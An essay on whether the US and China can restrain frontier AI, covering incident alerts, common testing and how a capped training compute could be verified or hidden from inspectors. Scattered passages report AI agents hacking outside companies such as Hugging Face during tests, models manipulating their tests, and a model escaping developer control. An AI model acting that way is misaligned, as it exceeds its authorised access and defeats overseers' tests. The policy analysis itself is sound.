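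Bessent saw no conflict between the two events. He told CNBC that a rule about humans in military decisions had "nothing to do with competition", and that keeping the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Cold War history partly supports his view, since the Soviet Union signed the 1972 arms control agreements even though the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc before, during and after the negotiations.

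The comparison is weaker where the two countries might want to limit computing power itself. American export controls did not stop the Soviet Union from matching the United States in missiles, so by 1972 each could offer the other an equal limit. The chip rule aims to keep China behind. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Business Times report of November 2026, cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to such chips overseas. With its companies facing that prospect, the Chinese government has good reason to suspect that any limit the United States proposes would also serve to keep China behind.

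Trump's opposition to global AI rules leaves room for a bargain with China. At the Shenzhen meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders, he said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The article also cites a Chinese account in which he called for cooperation with China on "super intelligence". A president can reject a worldwide regulator and still make a deal with one rival, and the American–Soviet agreements on missiles and warships were also bilateral. Trump's reluctance in September to add guardrails is the greater obstacle, because it applies to limits of any kind.

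### Concessions and what they cost

In December 1988 Gorbachev made the kind of sacrifice that Kupchan expects in the first phase. He announced that the Soviet army would shrink by 500,000 men and withdraw 5,000 tanks from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. NATO could count the departing tanks, and a government planning to invade Western Europe would have needed them.

The statement in Lima and the understanding in Shenzhen do not meet this standard, because a government planning to use AI aggressively could have agreed to both. The agreements to hold talks required only officials' time. Trump also told Xi in Shenzhen that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence, but Washington had used that phrase for decades.

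The best candidate for an American concession is the permission for Nvidia to sell China its H200 chip, which is useful for training AI. But Washington still withholds more powerful chips and presents the H200 as the most powerful it will allow. Bessent said that China was placing few orders because it wanted to develop its own chips. Beijing has little reason to reciprocate a concession it does not much want. The November rule then took back other access that Chinese companies were using.

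China has not made a substantial concession on AI either. Xi called for human control at both autumn summits, and in July he asked for shared international rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai. But he has not offered to hold back a Chinese model, open a laboratory to American specialists or stop the copying of American models that Washington complains about. Beijing could answer that the country with the lead should go first, and Kupchan's cases support this, since the stronger side usually moved first in them.

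The two governments reciprocate more readily over trade. They have proposed tariff cuts on about $30 billion of each other's goods, mostly ones that neither considers sensitive, such as farm products and holiday decorations. They have also extended their trade truce, but only by two months, to 10 January 2027. This looks a little like the reciprocal restraint of Kupchan's second phase, but the stakes are too low to reveal much about either side's intentions.

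The US–China AI dialogue also depends a good deal on Trump and Xi personally. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes Trump telling Xi that "as long as you and I are in charge" the two countries would never have a problem. That assurance ends with Trump's term. The US–Soviet naval agreement of 1972 lasted through several changes of leader in both countries, partly because the officers who ran it kept their jobs. The AI dialogue has no comparable body of specialists yet.

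Since May the American and Chinese governments have said that they are building a "constructive" relationship of strategic stability. In American–Soviet arms control, strategic stability usually meant that neither side could gain by striking first. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing*, compares the two governments' accounts of the summit and finds that they meant different things by the phrase. She calls this a "mutually useful ambiguity". It helps leaders who need something to announce, but is less helpful to officials who have to decide whether the other side has broken its word.

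The incident channel could give either government a chance to make the first risky concession. If an American model escaped its developer's control and Washington told Beijing before anyone else could find out, China would learn of a weakness that it might exploit. A government seeking every advantage would keep quiet, so telling Beijing would be some evidence of good intentions. Argentina and Brazil built confidence in a similar way by giving each other early notice about uranium enrichment. In his speech of 10 November, Bessent still described the channel as something the two governments were setting up.

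## Do these differences rule out restraint over frontier AI?

A pessimist could turn Kupchan's theory into a short argument about AI:

1. Great powers keep up mutual restraint only where the three conditions hold.
2. The United States and China do not meet the three conditions.
3. Restraint over frontier AI is mutual restraint of the kind that depends on the conditions.
4. The United States and China therefore cannot keep up restraint over frontier AI.

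Kupchan does not make this argument. His conditions are for stable peace, and the concert he proposed with Haass would include China. The first premise is false as stated. The five powers of the Concert of Europe restrained one another despite their different regimes and religions, and Washington and Moscow limited their missiles although they met none of the conditions. The second premise is largely true, though American courts and elections work and the two economies are more alike than they were in 1972.

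The pessimist can repair the argument by narrowing the first premise. Perhaps rivals can do without Kupchan's conditions when a limit requires little sacrifice or is easy to check, and need them only when it forces each side to reveal secrets and reduce its defenses. The argument then depends on whether restraint over frontier AI is that demanding, which varies with what the two governments agree to do.

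### Five grades of AI restraint

The shallowest agreement would have both governments announce the same principle, and the deepest would let foreign inspectors into their data centres.

| Grade | What each side must reveal | Who loses at home | Which condition matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel statements | Nothing | Almost nobody | None |
| Incident notification | That a model has misbehaved, and roughly how | The developer concerned, and officials who want to hide or exploit the weakness | Institutionalized restraint, because an unchecked government can more easily hide an accident |
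| Keeping powerful models from non-state groups | Safeguards against theft and misuse | Developers that give their models away, and companies that use those models | Social order, because each government has to control its own companies |
| Common testing | Test methods and some results | Developers that have to delay a release | Institutionalized restraint, because independent testers are easier to believe |
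| Verified limits on training | Where the chips are and what they are doing | Frontier developers, chipmakers and armed forces | Institutionalized restraint and social order |

Cultural commonality, the condition that the two countries most clearly fail, matters least here and does not appear in the last column. Prejudice might lead officials to disbelieve a true warning, but none of these agreements requires Americans and Chinese to feel related.

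The two governments could issue more parallel statements than their rivalry suggests. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) finds that governments of very different kinds worry about the same four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that escape human control. China's standards committee and an American draft bill also define the most advanced models by about the same amount of training computation, roughly 10²⁶ calculations, though sharing a definition doesn't require either government to limit anything.

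Incident notification requires more of both governments, because a warning exposes a weakness. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent proposed the idea to Chinese officials in Manhattan in September and left out chip export controls, avoiding one of the negotiators' hardest disputes. A recent incident illustrated the need for alerts. During a test that summer, an OpenAI agent reportedly broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, an open-source model from the Chinese developer Z.ai helped contain the breach.

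A government without checks at home can more easily keep such an accident quiet. In 1986 the Soviet Union said nothing in public about the Chernobyl disaster for two days, until Swedish instruments had detected the radiation. An escaped model might leave no trace that a foreign government could recognise. Even with more openness at home, American officials might prefer to repair the weakness before telling Beijing. Political quarrels, over Taiwan or other issues, can also interrupt communication. ChinaTalk's *how trump and xi can do ai safety*, by a veteran American diplomat, describes how contacts shrank sharply after NATO bombed China's embassy in Belgrade and after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese jet.

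Each government has to control its own companies to keep powerful models from terrorists and criminals, and both are learning to do so. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that Washington has used export controls to decide who may use the most capable American models, and that Beijing is moving towards keeping its own most capable models closed. The developer of a closed model can cut off a dangerous user, but anyone can download the numbers that make an open-weight model work, and nobody can recall them afterwards.

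Such a rule would hurt both Chinese developers, who have won many foreign users with open models, and their American customers. MacCarthy lists Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash among the users of Chinese models. He also cites an analyst's estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Companies in both countries would probably resist the rule, much as Kupchan would predict, but they would be defending trade between the rivals, whereas the losers he describes want to stop it.

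Under common testing, both countries would check new models for the same dangerous abilities before release. MacCarthy suggests that a neutral technical body write the standards and authorised auditors apply them. But the tests themselves are useful to a rival. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that a test of hacking ability can also help to train it. If a test gives a model 500 systems to break into and scores each attempt automatically, a developer could train its model on repeated attempts, rewarding each success, until it became a much better hacker. The two governments would therefore do better to share descriptions of their methods, and perhaps results, before they shared the tests.

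A good result also means little unless the company releases the same model the auditors tested. An auditor who can publish bad results or go to court is easier to believe than one who answers to the same officials as the developer, so institutionalized restraint, Kupchan's first condition, makes audits more credible. But the American government classifies its own pre-release tests, so Washington has little advantage at present.

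### A verified cap on training compute

The pessimist's third premise is most plausible for limits on training, where each side would have to inspect the other's industry. Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They would be limiting computing power, or compute, because inspectors can count the chips that supply it. But compute is an imperfect measure of how capable a model is. SALT I froze missile launchers but let each side add warheads, and a compute cap would let developers improve their algorithms and get a stronger model from the same number of calculations.

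Inspectors would first need to know where the chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a simple method. Each side declares its data centres, and foreign inspectors visit them, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Inspectors could also follow new chips from the factory, because so few companies make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, that three companies make the memory they need, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. This is awkward for Beijing, because none of those companies is Chinese and inspectors would also need access to China's own chip factories.

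Inspectors next have to find out what the chips are doing. The usual proposal is compute accounting. The operator declares all its work, and the inspectors check whether enough chip time is left over for a violation. A data centre with 500,000 chips has 15 million chip-days in a 30-day month. If the inspectors rerun a sample of the declared work and can account for 14 million, one million chip-days are missing. At about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ useful calculations per chip per day of training, those could supply 3.5 × 10²⁵ calculations, about a third of the cap. Three months with gaps of that size could let the operator exceed the cap.

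Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) find in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that electricity readings alone only weakly limit hidden computing. They also find that rerunning declared work could at best reduce what a cheat can hide to about 6 per cent of capacity.

Scher and Thiergart prefer to limit the connections between chips. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and only slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry answers to users' questions but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors would mostly check cables and would not need to read any code.

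Both countries would want to hide nearly everything else, especially the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, whereas an inspector at a Soviet missile factory could not carry home a missile. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the conflict between proving compliance and protecting secrets, and cites a judgment that nobody can yet verify a chip's work in detail without seeing the customer's code or data. Even the sample reruns would need a data centre that both countries trusted not to leak. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record a data centre's traffic without relying on a processor that both sides trust. That would remove one obstacle, but it would not address undeclared data centres.

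### How soon would cheating show?

A large diversion of chips at a declared data centre would show up within one or two accounting periods. Cameras and cables would reveal some breaches sooner, and a government that turned inspectors away would in effect be admitting that it was hiding something.

An undeclared data centre is much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably spot a site with the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. In one set of satellite images, an automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same coolers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

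These estimates assume nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government is hiding one, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think a site of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect they could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

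They estimate how large a hidden site could be but not how long it could stay hidden. However, one can calculate how much time the other side would have to find it. The table assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's usual maximum, and that the site runs without interruption.

| Calculations used in training | Time needed with 10,000 hidden chips | Time needed with 100,000 hidden chips |
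|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 1 month | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ | 10 months | 1 month |
| 10²⁷ | 8 years | 10 months |

Published proposals for a strict cap on training compute range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ floating-point operations. A government with a secret site of 10,000 chips would need eight years to reach the highest cap, which would give foreign spies a fair chance of noticing, but only about three days to reach the lowest. A stricter cap may therefore be safer in principle but much harder to enforce. Enforcement would also get harder as algorithms improve, because the two governments would have to lower the cap to keep out the same dangerous abilities.

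Reaching the cap would not by itself give a government a decisive lead. To train a model with ten times the compute allowed under a 10²⁶ cap, it would have to secretly divert 100,000 chips, build a site and find the power, then run the chips undetected for ten months. The other side could discover the plan at any of these steps. But the warning time would still be short by the standards of arms control, since the Krasnoyarsk radar was years from being useful when American satellites found it.

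### Does inspection require friendship?

History partly supports the pessimist. The missile agreements of 1972 relied on satellites for verification, while the inspections under the INF Treaty and between Argentina and Brazil began only when those rivalries were already easing. If rivals accept intrusive inspection only once they are becoming friends, a compute cap would have to wait until the United States and China do so, which is unlikely under Kupchan's conditions.

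The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that a one-party state and a democracy can both accept foreign inspectors in their factories. The United States and China both joined it in 1997, despite lacking compatible social orders or a common culture, and both admit international inspectors to private chemical plants under rules that protect trade secrets. The example has limits, because neither country had much use for chemical weapons, whereas both consider AI essential to their power. Congress also let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and no member has ever used its right to demand a surprise visit to a suspected site.

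Kupchan expects openness to reassure a rival because it reveals a government's intentions. A compute cap requires only access to particular buildings under agreed rules. China could let inspectors count chips without holding an election, just as the Soviet Union could let inspectors watch the gate at Votkinsk without allowing a free press.

Technical checks could narrow the access further, but they are not ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on projects that use thousands of chips for months. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three, whistleblowers, staff interviews and spying, depend on people. Baker and colleagues think a determined state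 could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by Chinese and Western researchers, also finds that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

Until that work succeeds, physical access can often take its place. Scher and Thiergart argue that governments with enough political will could use inspectors where they lack secure devices. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China, goes further and would require operators to switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. This would reassure the other side without revealing secrets, but it would be very expensive.

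Whistleblowers and interviews need the least preparation and depend most on a country's form of government. An American engineer who exposed a secret data centre could face prosecution, but could also find a reporter, a lawyer and a sympathetic member of Congress. A Chinese engineer would have none of these and might be tried as a spy. The two countries could agree to protect such people, but each would have to believe that the other's police would obey. Institutionalized restraint therefore helps most with hidden sites, where technical checks work worst.

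This asymmetry would probably trouble Washington more than Beijing. China's spies could draw on a free press, public building permits and company accounts, while American spies would have to work harder for the same information. The pessimist is partly right, because a compute cap depends in part on one of Kupchan's conditions. But a higher cap depends less on that condition, because a site large enough to break it quickly is also large enough to see from space.

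### Is regime difference the obstacle?

Some writers think democracies should decide how AI develops before they bargain with Beijing. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in AI, deny its adversaries advanced chips, and then offer other countries a share of the benefits. He has since called for slowing frontier development, eventually with China's participation. But according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), he still warns that Chinese companies could pull ahead and endanger national security.

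The strongest reason to distrust China's promises is that outsiders can't see anyone who would punish Xi for breaking them. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme shows how long a closed state can deceive its partners. The best reply is that inspections exist for governments whose promises can't be trusted. Inspections work for declared data centres but much less well for hidden ones. The case for inspections also applies to the United States, because its presidents can legally abandon their predecessors' agreements.

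China Books Review's *Before parity* makes a different case for caution. It points to China's cyber espionage and the hostile software it has planted in other countries' networks in advance of any conflict. It also argues, by analogy with the Soviet Union, that a credible conversation about control must wait until China's AI is about as capable as America's. Neither reason depends on China being a one-party state, since a democratic China that lagged behind and spied as much would pose the same problem.

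The Soviet analogy only partly holds. Moscow had roughly caught up in missiles by the 1972 agreements, but was far behind in 1963, when it accepted the hotline and a treaty banning atmospheric nuclear tests. Rivals can apparently agree on shallow forms of restraint before they are equals. *Before parity* itself recommends some, including joint efforts to keep dangerous models from non-state groups.

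The gap in AI capability between the two countries may matter more to a cap on training than the difference between their systems of government. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should therefore be ready to threaten "throttling" and then give it up in return for a mutual deal on the pace of development. China's objection to second place is an example of Mearsheimer's worry about relative gains, which would arise between two democracies as well. A threat might get China to sign, but a government that signs under pressure has more reason to cheat. Beijing would more easily accept a cap set well above the present frontier, because China would have room to catch up, but such a cap would restrain nobody for a while. Letting China catch up also conflicts directly with the strategy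 of keeping democracies ahead. If Beijing will negotiate a cap only as a near equal, and Washington is trying to stop it from becoming one, there may never be a good time to negotiate.

Chinese observers have their own doubts about the United States. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, complains that Washington asks to discuss shared risks while expanding sanctions and export controls and treating Chinese AI as a strategic threat. She also criticizes Beijing, which she says has not stated publicly what it wants from the dialogue. In a blunter post, quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), Chinese state television demands proof that American rules bind American companies before Washington asks China to restrict anything.

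The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, answers that the United States has already met much of this demand. The government used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market for weeks, and Illinois will require independent audits of frontier developers from 2028. But the Center also describes the federal system for approving models as secret, so Beijing has to take much of it on trust, which is not what Kupchan would expect from the more open country.

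No rule for companies can stop a future president from leaving an agreement, so the better answer to Chinese doubts is to limit the harm to the side that stays. If a president expelled China's inspectors, Beijing would know the same day and could resume training at once. The time it spent under the cap would be a real loss, but it would not have dismantled anything that takes years to rebuild.

Xiao nevertheless thinks the two governments can work together despite their distrust. She would start by addressing misuse by non-state groups and setting up emergency contact points between agencies. The Center for American Progress also argues that an agreement requires self-interest rather than trust. It suggests that Beijing's interest might be political survival, since the Communist Party wants above all to stay in power and an AI system that spread chaos across the country could threaten its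 rule. The party probably believes it can manage its own developers, so it has more to fear from an American company that rushes out a model under pressure from investors. On this account, a government that nobody can vote out may want restraint because it fears losing control.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing with each other, which makes bold joint action very difficult. Bessent showed how the two motives combine when he said in September that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause." A shared danger gives each side a reason to want a limit, but each would still need a way to know whether the other was keeping it.

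Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, accepts this and proposes a plan that takes it into account. Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, would have the two governments agree on warning signs and on which kinds of development would slow or stop if those signs appeared. She writes that perfect verification is impossible, so the aim should be to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that complying is in each side's interest. Her warning signs include a sharp rise in chip use, which inspectors could see. They also include models that try to manipulate their tests and rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, which inspectors could learn about only from inside a company. Her plan therefore requires more access than a compute cap would, although it requires less trust than a promise.

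The shared danger may also still be too abstract to motivate restraint. The Concert's members had lived through the disaster they feared, whereas American and Chinese leaders have had only warnings. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had hacked outside companies during tests. Both companies paused training on new models, strengthened their safeguards and then largely resumed. Two months later the American and Chinese governments agreed on an alert channel, which required none of Kupchan's conditions, but neither accepted a limit on training.
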